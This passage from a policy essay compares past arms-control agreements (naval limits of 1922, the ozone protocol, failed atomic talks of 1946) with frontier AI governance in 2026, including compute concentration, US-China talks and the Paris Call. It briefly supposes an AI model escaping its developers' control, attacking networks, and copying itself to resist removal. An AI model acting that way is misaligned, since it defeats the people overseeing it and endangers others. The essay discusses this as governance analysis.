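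The lead also made American officials less worried about failure. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much closer, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The outcome of the race was less certain than most officials believed. A veil of uncertainty can influence a government only if the government recognizes that it is uncertain, and one that is confident of staying ahead has little reason to give up its lead in return for protection against losing it.

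But an American government without a lead might not have got an agreement either. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up on a Soviet bomb. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have made a deal possible, but consider them all remote from what happened.

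Later history gives some support to the parity explanation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other. That treaty was also much easier for the superpowers to accept, because it let them keep their bombs while most other members promised never to acquire any.

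### Seventy battleships

The naval powers that met in Washington in November 1921 knew what was at stake. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of the time, and the American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy. Both countries had continued large building programmes after the First World War, which forced Britain to try to keep up.

All three governments wanted to spend less. Japan's parliament had just passed a budget that gave half the national revenue to armaments, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921). Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister during the conference, preferred to spend the money on infrastructure and education. The war had exhausted Britain, which risked becoming the third-largest naval power if the naval race went on. The United States could best afford to continue, but public opinion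 favoured disarmament and Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress for talks.

On the first day of the Washington naval conference, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap those under construction and accept fixed ratios between their fleets. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), follows this plan with some exceptions.

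| Country | Capital ships it could keep at first | Their total tonnage | Later limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | about 501,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | about 580,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | about 301,000 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | about 221,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | about 183,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The hardest dispute was over Japan's share. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of the American total, and the Americans would allow only 60. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that planners in both countries made much the same calculation, expecting a war in the western Pacific, where Japan would have the advantage of fighting near home. If an American fleet of 100 lost 30 per cent of its strength on the way, it would arrive with 70, which would match a Japanese fleet of 70 but beat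 one of 60. Both sides therefore knew how much the extra 10 per cent mattered, and any gain for one was a loss for the other.

They settled it by adding another issue. The head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American possessions of Guam and the Philippines. Without better bases there, the US Navy would struggle to fight near Japan at the start of a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that Hughes agreed because Congress would not have paid for major bases in peacetime anyway. The United States gave up something it did not expect to get, much as it later renounced orbital bombs it had little use for. But it also scrapped ships it was already building, which no party to the Antarctic or space treaties had to do.

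Britain and the United States agreed to have equal navies. Britain gave up its old superiority but avoided a race it expected to lose. The United States gained equality with the world's largest navy without having to build the ships. Japan did not get equality, and Katō had to overrule angry naval officers in the delegation. But Japan did get a fleet strong enough to defend its own waters, so the treaty depended on a balance of what the fleets could do, and the ratio was only part of that balance.

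Battleships were also easy to count. The treaty named all 70 that the five powers could keep at first. It specified how to scrap the rest, including which guns and machinery to remove within six months. A government that began a replacement had to tell the other powers the date it laid the keel, the ship's dimensions and its displacement. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

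*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that arms control is difficult mainly because it needs monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance but not enough to endanger the state being watched. A count of battleships met this condition fairly well, because it told a rival little that would help it attack. But a survey of Soviet uranium and atomic plants might have given American bombers a list of targets.

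The same treaty also limited aircraft carriers, a weapon of uncertain value that few navies had any experience with in 1922. It allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of carriers each, more than either had, and classed existing carriers as "experimental" so that navies could replace them at any age. The powers agreed to real cuts in the ships they knew to be valuable and set a generous ceiling for the ones they were unsure about. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument from uncertainty predicts, though a looser limit also seemed safer because there were fewer carriers.

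### How the naval limits ended

The navies soon competed in building cruisers, smaller warships whose total tonnage the treaty had not limited. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too. As NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records, the five powers also agreed to put off building replacement battleships until after 1936.

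By then many Japanese officers opposed the whole system. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which lapsed for all five powers on 31 December 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the text of its successor, whose preamble names only the United States, France, and Britain with its empire. Japan then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, at almost twice the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

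Japanese politics had changed, though nobody had learned anything new about the value of battleships. Ultranationalists and officers with plans for an empire had displaced the politicians who worried about cost. Takahashi, finance minister again, was still resisting higher naval spending when rebel soldiers killed him in February 1936. The National Interest argues that the treaty had left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, and that its naval leaders failed to see how well this served them. If so, the terms were still good for Japan's security when it left. The powers had come together because they all wanted to save money, and the agreement did not last once one government stopped caring about the expense.

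### Chemicals that harmed their makers too

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and safe to handle, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs released anywhere thin the layer worldwide, including over the country that made them.

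The United States and Western Europe produced most of the world's CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the total. Governments therefore knew how different rules would affect them. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in talks in the early 1980s it and several allies proposed that others do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, proposed capping new capacity instead. Each side's proposal would have cost it almost nothing. In March 1985 they settled for a convention in Vienna that provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

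Two months later British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, treats this ozone hole as a warning that created the urgency for a treaty. The hole probably did increase public pressure, but scientists had not yet proved its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. A research team published strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible about two weeks later. The negotiators knew that ozone had fallen and had a plausible explanation, and they agreed to halve CFC consumption in industrial countries by the end of the 1990s. After the evidence improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

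The United States had strong reasons to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run, and that avoiding skin cancers would be worth more than a trillion dollars even if no other country joined. In the coalition game described earlier, the United States had a very high benefit rate.

Substitutes made limits on CFCs less costly for producers. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market, so The Option Space overstates the case when it says that the company had already developed profitable ones. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business. American producers had come to expect tighter rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. DuPont could hope to replace an old product with a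 more expensive one, whereas the mining companies that fought the Moon Agreement feared losing a future business.

### Trade limits and payments

A country that stayed out of the protocol could still benefit from the restored ozone layer, and factories might move there to escape the rules. The protocol therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later, members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

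The effect of such rules depends on how many countries have joined. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 2 in trade for each trading partner that has joined. If three partners have joined, it loses 6 and stays out, but if eight have joined, it loses 16 and should join too. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so the trade rules affected large markets from the start.

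A threat was not enough to bring in poorer countries, which had done little of the damage but expected to buy many more refrigerators. The protocol gave those with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but this did not satisfy China or India. In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up a fund that would pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They planned to raise $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The side payment worked much as in the three-state example, partly because engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory, which left governments less room to exaggerate their needs.

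Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was fairly easy to check. Few factories made CFCs, and governments reported production, imports and exports each year. Scientists could also measure the gases in the air without entering anyone's territory. In 2018 one team found that emissions of a banned CFC had risen, and in 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

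The Option Space reports that every country has ratified the protocol and that the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. In the games described earlier, a coalition of similar countries usually stops at three members. The trade limits, the fund and the very high benefits for the largest countries explain most of the difference.

### What took the place of uncertainty

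Governments in 1922 and 1987 knew roughly which terms would favour them, and they fought over shares. They agreed because the lack of an agreement was hurting all of them and they could see a way to divide the gains.

| | Battleships, 1922 | Ozone, 1987 | Atomic bombs, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of having no agreement | A building race that strained budgets | Damage to health in every country | An arms race that neither government feared enough |
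| Balance between the main parties | Britain and the United States equal, Japan strong near home | Large producers on both sides of the Atlantic | Only one had the bomb |
| Compensation | A freeze on Pacific bases | Extra time for poorer countries, and later money | Know-how, but only after control was in place |
| Way to check compliance | Counting large ships | Trade figures and air samples | Access to secret sites across the Soviet Union |

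The talks of 1946 had none of these in a form that both sides accepted, so we cannot tell from them which one mattered most. The successful agreements suggest that strict equality is not necessary. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol ranged from the United States to countries that made no CFCs at all. In both cases the parties found a way to compensate for the inequality. It is harder to say what could have compensated the Soviet Union for remaining without the bomb, or the United States for giving it up while Soviet troops stayed in central Europe.

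The technology being limited also mattered. Battleships had no use except war, and CFCs soon had replacements. Atomic energy could be used for bombs, but it was also expected to provide cheap electricity, so the American plan called for an authority to run the entire industry. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for arms control, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

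### Whether lasting rules need a disaster first

The Washington treaty followed a world war, and the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that durable international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a serious failure. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to new safety agreements, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. In their view, a crisis leaves less time for delay and makes it harder for any one party to block action. They think rapid progress on AI may become possible only after an AI crisis, and they advise governments to prepare treaty texts in advance.

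The Antarctic, space and seabed arms treaties were made without a prior disaster of the kind they address, and all three have lasted more than fifty years. The word "rarely" allows for these exceptions. But these treaties required states to give up very little. A disaster works differently, by leaving states worse off without a rule.

A disaster often produces no treaty. The Option Space compares several nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no international agreement, since the harm stayed within one country. Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan. After Chernobyl, whose fallout spread across Europe, states concluded two conventions within five months. They could because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom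 both Cold War blocs trusted. The conventions covered warning other countries of an accident and providing help afterwards, and did not require any government to close a reactor. After COVID-19, countries sought more ambitious terms and took over three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, without the United States.

An attack that shows how terrible a weapon is also shows how useful it can be to its owner, whereas a reactor accident makes reactors look worse to everyone. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced many scientists and officials that the world had to control atomic energy, but it also led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme.

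## AI in 2026: how large the stakes are and who holds them

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already earns companies more than $100 billion a year, and armies use it in war. It therefore doesn't meet the condition that did most to make the treaties on Antarctica, space and seabed weapons acceptable, which was low near-term value. It meets the other two conditions in part. Nobody knows how large the gains from AI will become, and the United States is clearly ahead but may not stay ahead.

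### What companies earn and what armies gain

OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are the two best-known companies whose main business is frontier AI. Their combined run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a regulatory filing described in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). That was nine times the figure at the end of 2025.

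OpenAI's revenue is less clear. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion a year in October. Parekh (2026), in the late-November newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI*, still gave about $70 billion, and valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each. By contrast, when governments negotiated over minerals in Antarctica, on the Moon and on the deep seabed, no company had yet made money from them.

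Companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, so its revenue must keep growing for it to pay its bills. A treaty that slowed AI development could cause losses within a few years for AI companies and the firms that lend to them or build for them, whereas the American firms that fought the Moon Agreement were defending profits decades away.

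Armies have also seen what AI can do in practice. The US military uses Maven, a system made by the company Palantir, to help officers find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war on Iran, which began that February. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

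Most American officials in the 1960s doubted that bombs in orbit would be useful. But officers who have worked with Maven, a military AI system, know how it speeds up a campaign, even if they disagree about its errors. Maven also reportedly ran on Claude, which Anthropic sells to businesses. A treaty could ban missiles on the seabed without affecting any civilian industry, but a limit on the models behind military AI would also affect the companies that use them for office work.

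### How much of it is American

The main input to frontier AI is computing power, which comes from millions of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates who has these chips. Its figures, and others based on them, show that the technology is concentrated.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US share of the world's frontier AI computing power | about 75% |
| China's share | 10 to 15% |
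| European Union's share | under 5% |
| Share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Capacity of a major Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia | 7% of the world's largest |

The higher figure for China comes from a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, and the lower one from an earlier Epoch AI estimate in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* also reports that by the end of 2025 China had only about as much AI computing power as one American company, Oracle. Epoch AI calculated the five big companies' share, and its *Geopolitics of AI* compares the data centres.

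These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, which would raise the Chinese share. It also assigns chips to the company that owns them, wherever the data centre is, and American companies often build abroad. Even a generous allowance for smuggling would probably leave the United States several times ahead.

Often one company owns the chips and another uses them to build models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American or belong to American companies, though Epoch AI says it knows the American industry better than those of other countries.

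In 1922 Japan accepted a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one only because the Americans also agreed not to build up their Pacific bases. China has between 13 and 20 per cent as much computing power as the United States, so a treaty that fixed present ratios would be hard for any Chinese leader to accept. A treaty that set equal limits would require the United States to shut down most of its computing power or let China catch up. The gap is closer to that of 1946 than to that of 1922, though China already has the technology, while the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb.

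### How far behind Chinese models are

China is much closer when measured by what the models can do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 comparison of skills useful for hacking and defending computers. The best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months.

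This comparison covers one kind of skill and only models that the public can use. Leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be larger. But a country with perhaps a fifth as much computing power is still close behind, which suggests that computing power does not decide everything. A follower can learn from published research and from using the leader's products, and it does not have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments.

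The two measures support different expectations about how long the American lead will last. An American official who looks at chips may conclude that it will last, since building more data centres takes years. One who looks at models may conclude that a pause of more than six months would end it. Both have reason to refuse limits that apply only to the United States, but the second has more reason to want limits that also apply to China.

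### Governments that have already noticed

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market. Washington tightened the restrictions again just before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

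The US government has also begun to supervise its own AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before their release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis published in October calls the result a licensing system in practice. This could give supporters of a treaty some encouragement, since a government that can take a model off the market in a day could also enforce an international limit on its own companies.

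Official interest in AI grew quickly. In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States divided the world into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to its best chips. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht thought India and the European Union did so little to get better terms because their diplomats did not understand what was at stake. If he was right, many governments were still unaware of the stakes in early 2025, but only because they had not paid attention, and they would understand them as soon as they studied the subject.

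### What is still uncertain

The size of the eventual gains is very hard to estimate. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, 2026). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives one reason the pace of progress could change. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so for a few years OpenAI and Anthropic can grow by taking a bigger share of it. After that, they can keep growing at the same rate only if AI transforms the economy enough to pay for the expansion. Otherwise, progress will slow by around the end of the decade.

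This is level uncertainty, but the low estimate for AI is already high, unlike in the island example, where the metal might be worth 5 or 500. Suppose a government thinks AI will bring it either 100 or 10,000. It would expect to lose at least 100 from a ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted a ban on weapons in orbit even when the low estimate was close to zero.

The risk of a catastrophe is just as uncertain. Parekh reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their companies' own unreleased models can do. The dangers officials discuss include AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, AI that attacks computer networks, and AI that its developers can no longer control. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that developers will lose control, and informed people disagree widely about it.

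It is somewhat easier to judge who will gain, at least between countries and for the next few years. The United States has most of the chips, most of the leading companies and a small lead in models. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Some 190 other countries can therefore be fairly sure they will not lead. They are in the position of countries without rockets in 1967, or without mining ships in the 1970s.

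Which company will lead is much less certain. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and has since overtaken OpenAI's, which was $13 billion that August. The world's stock of chips is also growing quickly. Between July and September 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, a common standard of comparison. That is about a tenth of the entire world's stock in May, which was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If new capacity keeps arriving this fast, a country's share in 2026 will be a poor guide to its share in 2032. Officials can still be confident of the American lead when planning for the next election, but not when writing rules for the next thirty years.

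### The years when less seemed to be at stake

Governments reached no binding international agreement on AI before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when the stakes were still low, which suggests that low stakes are not enough to make agreement possible. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international body on AI with the backing of the G7, a group of rich democracies. According to Quartz, the United States blocked it, arguing that it would hold back American innovation. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted non-binding principles instead, and the G20 followed. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Quartz that such documents "don't really have teeth".

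The Canadian and French project began in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which gives advice and has no power to regulate. The United States had apparently objected more to rules than to meetings, and it joined as a founding member.

One reason for the failure is that AI was less like the untouched Moon than it now seems. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms were already everywhere and that businesses were using them to automate their operations. Search engines and advertising already depended on machine learning, and most of the companies that profited from it were American. The United States could see that it would bear much of the cost of regulation, even without knowing how large the industry would become.

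Governments also had nothing specific to prohibit. The Outer Space Treaty clearly forbids military bases on celestial bodies. Quartz contrasts this with the OECD's statement that AI "should benefit people and the planet", which is so vague that no government would oppose it or could be shown to have violated it. In 2018 diplomats could not have specified which dangerous models to ban, because researchers did not know which methods would produce which abilities.

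A third difference is that few leaders were afraid. Fear of conflict had helped bring about the Antarctic and space treaties, but governments had had no comparable scare over AI, so they saw no danger that a treaty would reduce. When near-term value is low, governments lose little by accepting limits, but they still need a reason to want them.

### What states agreed in 2026

Governments returned to the subject in 2026 with far more at stake. Trump visited China in May. In a commentary from Shanghai, Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more practical dialogue between the two countries. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). France did not sign, but it organised its own appeal a few weeks later.

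| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | United States and China | Hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents | Which incidents count and what follows an alert |
| Paris Call, 9 November | At least six states and ten companies | Develop common tests, share alerts and be able to shut models down | How much risk is too much, and what happens to those who break their word |
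| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | United States and China | Keep people involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as involvement |

At the Washington summit, Xi urged safeguards, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed on the incident channel, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares to the Cold War "red telephone". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Both governments confirmed the arrangement in written statements. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

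The channel needs rules that neither government has made public. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for sending an alert matters because each alert gives the other side information. If an American model escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, Washington would want Beijing to know that the attack was not deliberate. If the same model misbehaved inside a laboratory, a warning would tell Beijing how powerful it was. Each government therefore has good reason to report an attack by an escaped model but keep quiet about a laboratory incident.

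Before the November meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A country loses little by sharing a test, unless the test reveals what its own models can do, and it gains if its rival's models are safer.

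After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement as Bessent described it would allow almost any present practice, including giving an officer a few seconds to approve a target that Maven suggests. In Geneva that same week, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

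BigGo Finance reports that the two leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without discussing a definition. The same summit covered tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments. Combining these issues could help, because negotiators can trade concessions on AI for concessions on something else. The naval powers made similar trades across issues in 1922. But it could also make any promise on AI depend on a trade truce.

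The Paris Call is more detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Developers also agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to share warnings of serious incidents. However, the document sets no common limit on risk, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

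Lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Stanciuc names six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration was open to new signatories, which may explain why the Dutch list has more states.

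The absences matter more. Neither the United States nor China signed, though Bessent took part in the discussion. Of the five developers with the most computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic signed but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not. A company that signs takes on some burdens that its competitors avoid. These burdens are small so far, and a company that already tests its models and can switch them off has little to change.

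None of these agreements stops anyone from building a more powerful model. Like the early treaties, they avoid regulating the activity their parties value most. But they prohibit much less than those treaties did, since the Outer Space Treaty permanently banned some specific acts.

### Harding's case for trying and Leicht's case for waiting

Verity Harding, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, has made the best-known case for the 1967 treaty as a precedent. Harding (2020) argues in *Lessons from history* that the treaty came about in a world at least as dangerous as today's. The negotiators did not know how large the scientific advance would be or when it would come, and the same uncertainty applies to AI. They agreed on a short text that covered a few things instead of waiting until they could foresee every problem. A political framework was in place by the time astronauts landed on the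 Moon.

Harding admits that the treaty has aged, since its drafters did not anticipate cheap launches, large private companies or space debris. She still considers its narrowness a strength, because a more complete treaty might never have been signed. She credits political leaders who looked beyond national success, and she thinks the usual story of a race between the United States and China gives too little weight to countries such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

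The history partly supports this, since tension did help push the superpowers towards a treaty. But they gave up little that they wanted. A comparable AI agreement would cover uses that neither the United States nor China values. For example, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want AI to make that decision. Harding's precedent is a good reason to look for more promises of this kind, but a weaker reason to expect limits on the models themselves.

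Khan also objected that a fixed text on AI would soon be out of date or turn out to be partly wrong, and this objection applies more strongly now than when Quartz reported it. He wanted a body that could adjust the rules. States usually find such a body harder to accept because they cannot know what it will decide, and it was one reason the Reagan administration rejected the seabed convention.

Leicht thinks attempts to govern advanced AI before it arrives are nearly certain to fail. On his account, the United States wants little from other countries on AI, since it can regulate most frontier AI through its own institutions. China cannot lead an agreement because Washington and countries that need American chips would distrust it. Middle powers have little leverage, and the two leading countries may see their proposals as an attempt to catch up. Verification would also require access to secrets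 that both leading countries increasingly guard, such as how they train their models.

The most original part of his argument is about timing. Negotiations take years, and meanwhile governments may change their minds several times about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became politically important, national leaders took over, reopened compromises that officials had reached, and nearly stopped the law from passing. Treaty negotiations that started with deepfakes and ended with military advantage would meet the same trouble. A shift in public opinion caused similar trouble for the Antarctic minerals convention.

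He would rather prepare for narrow deals that could be made after something has gone wrong. His models are the Washington naval treaty and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. He suggests that policy experts write short proposals in advance, which leaders could adopt in part during a crisis. He accepts that this is dangerous, because leaders in a hurry make bad treaties, and he notes that the Iran deal did not last.

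The events of 2026 fit Leicht's expectations better than Harding's. A middle power produced the most detailed text, and neither leading country signed it. The United States preferred to deal directly with China on a few practical matters. The incident channel fits Leicht's expectations less well, because the two governments set it up before any publicly known AI disaster between them. He considered small preventive steps of this sort very unlikely. This one may have been possible because it sets no limits on either country.

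His argument is also weakest for the greatest dangers. A crisis helps only if governments can still respond and it makes them want less of the technology. An AI-assisted attack could make one government seek a treaty and lead another to build faster, as Hiroshima did. Harding and Leicht are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both want a short, narrow agreement. They disagree about whether governments can be persuaded to sign one before they have been hurt.

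### Whether few leaders and a shared danger could help

A deal on frontier AI could start with just two parties, the United States and China, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons needed the consent of 128. The two countries together have about 85 to 90 per cent of the computing power, so a treaty binding both would cover most of the activity that matters. In the economists' games, small coalitions achieved little because everyone contributed to the problem. This is much less of a difficulty for frontier AI, as long as others remain far behind.

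Having few leaders makes negotiation easier but doesn't hide who they are. A shared danger can still help. Suppose, as a made-up example, that unrestrained competition would bring the leading country a gain of 60 and its rival 20, but would also carry some chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200. A treaty would remove that chance but slow both countries down, reducing their gains to 45 and 15.

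| Chance of disaster without a treaty | Leader expects without a treaty | Rival expects without a treaty | Who prefers the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 18 | Neither |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | Only the rival |
| 10% | 40 | 0 | Both |

The leader accepts limits once it thinks the chance is above 7.5 per cent, and the rival once it thinks it is above 2.5 per cent. Both know throughout who is ahead, so neither needs a veil of uncertainty to accept limits. The leader is harder to convince because it gives up more. This would fit the September summit, where Xi asked for safeguards and Trump resisted, although a country that is behind may also ask for safeguards to slow the leader down.

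The example leaves out two things that would make agreement harder. First, its countries care only about their own gains. If the leader also valued being ahead of its rival for military reasons, it would lose more by giving up some of its lead, and it would have to believe the danger was greater before signing. Second, its countries agree on the odds. In reality each government makes its own estimate, and a leader that wants to continue has a motive to accept the lowest one available.

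AI also has an unknown threshold, the problem that undid cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. No one can say how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it, so each government can assume that its next model will be safe and put off stopping until the one after. If tests could identify a particular ability that made disaster likely, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and resist removal, a treaty could prohibit that ability. Although the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described restrains nobody, it might help to identify such an ability.

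Concentration may also make compliance easier to check. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city and, like battleships, are hard to hide. But an inspector who counts chips from outside cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, the inspector would need to see some of what happens inside, where the most valuable secrets are. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore meet Coe and Vaynman's condition for safe monitoring more easily than a limit on how companies use them.

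## Proposals for AI agreements while the eventual leader is unknown

The United States leads in AI in 2026, but nobody can be sure who will lead once AI is far more capable. Since 2014 several researchers, many of them based in Oxford, have argued that the possible winners should agree to share the gains before they find out who wins. Their proposals depend on distributional uncertainty, which did little to bring about the treaties on Antarctica and space. Those treaties therefore offer little support for the proposals, and the case for them depends largely on whether the reasoning is convincing without precedents.

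### Bostrom's case for starting early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. If several projects were close to building it, and the first to succeed stood to gain a great deal, each would have a reason to neglect safety to win. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on collaboration, Bostrom expected that working together would leave more time for safety and spread the benefits more evenly.

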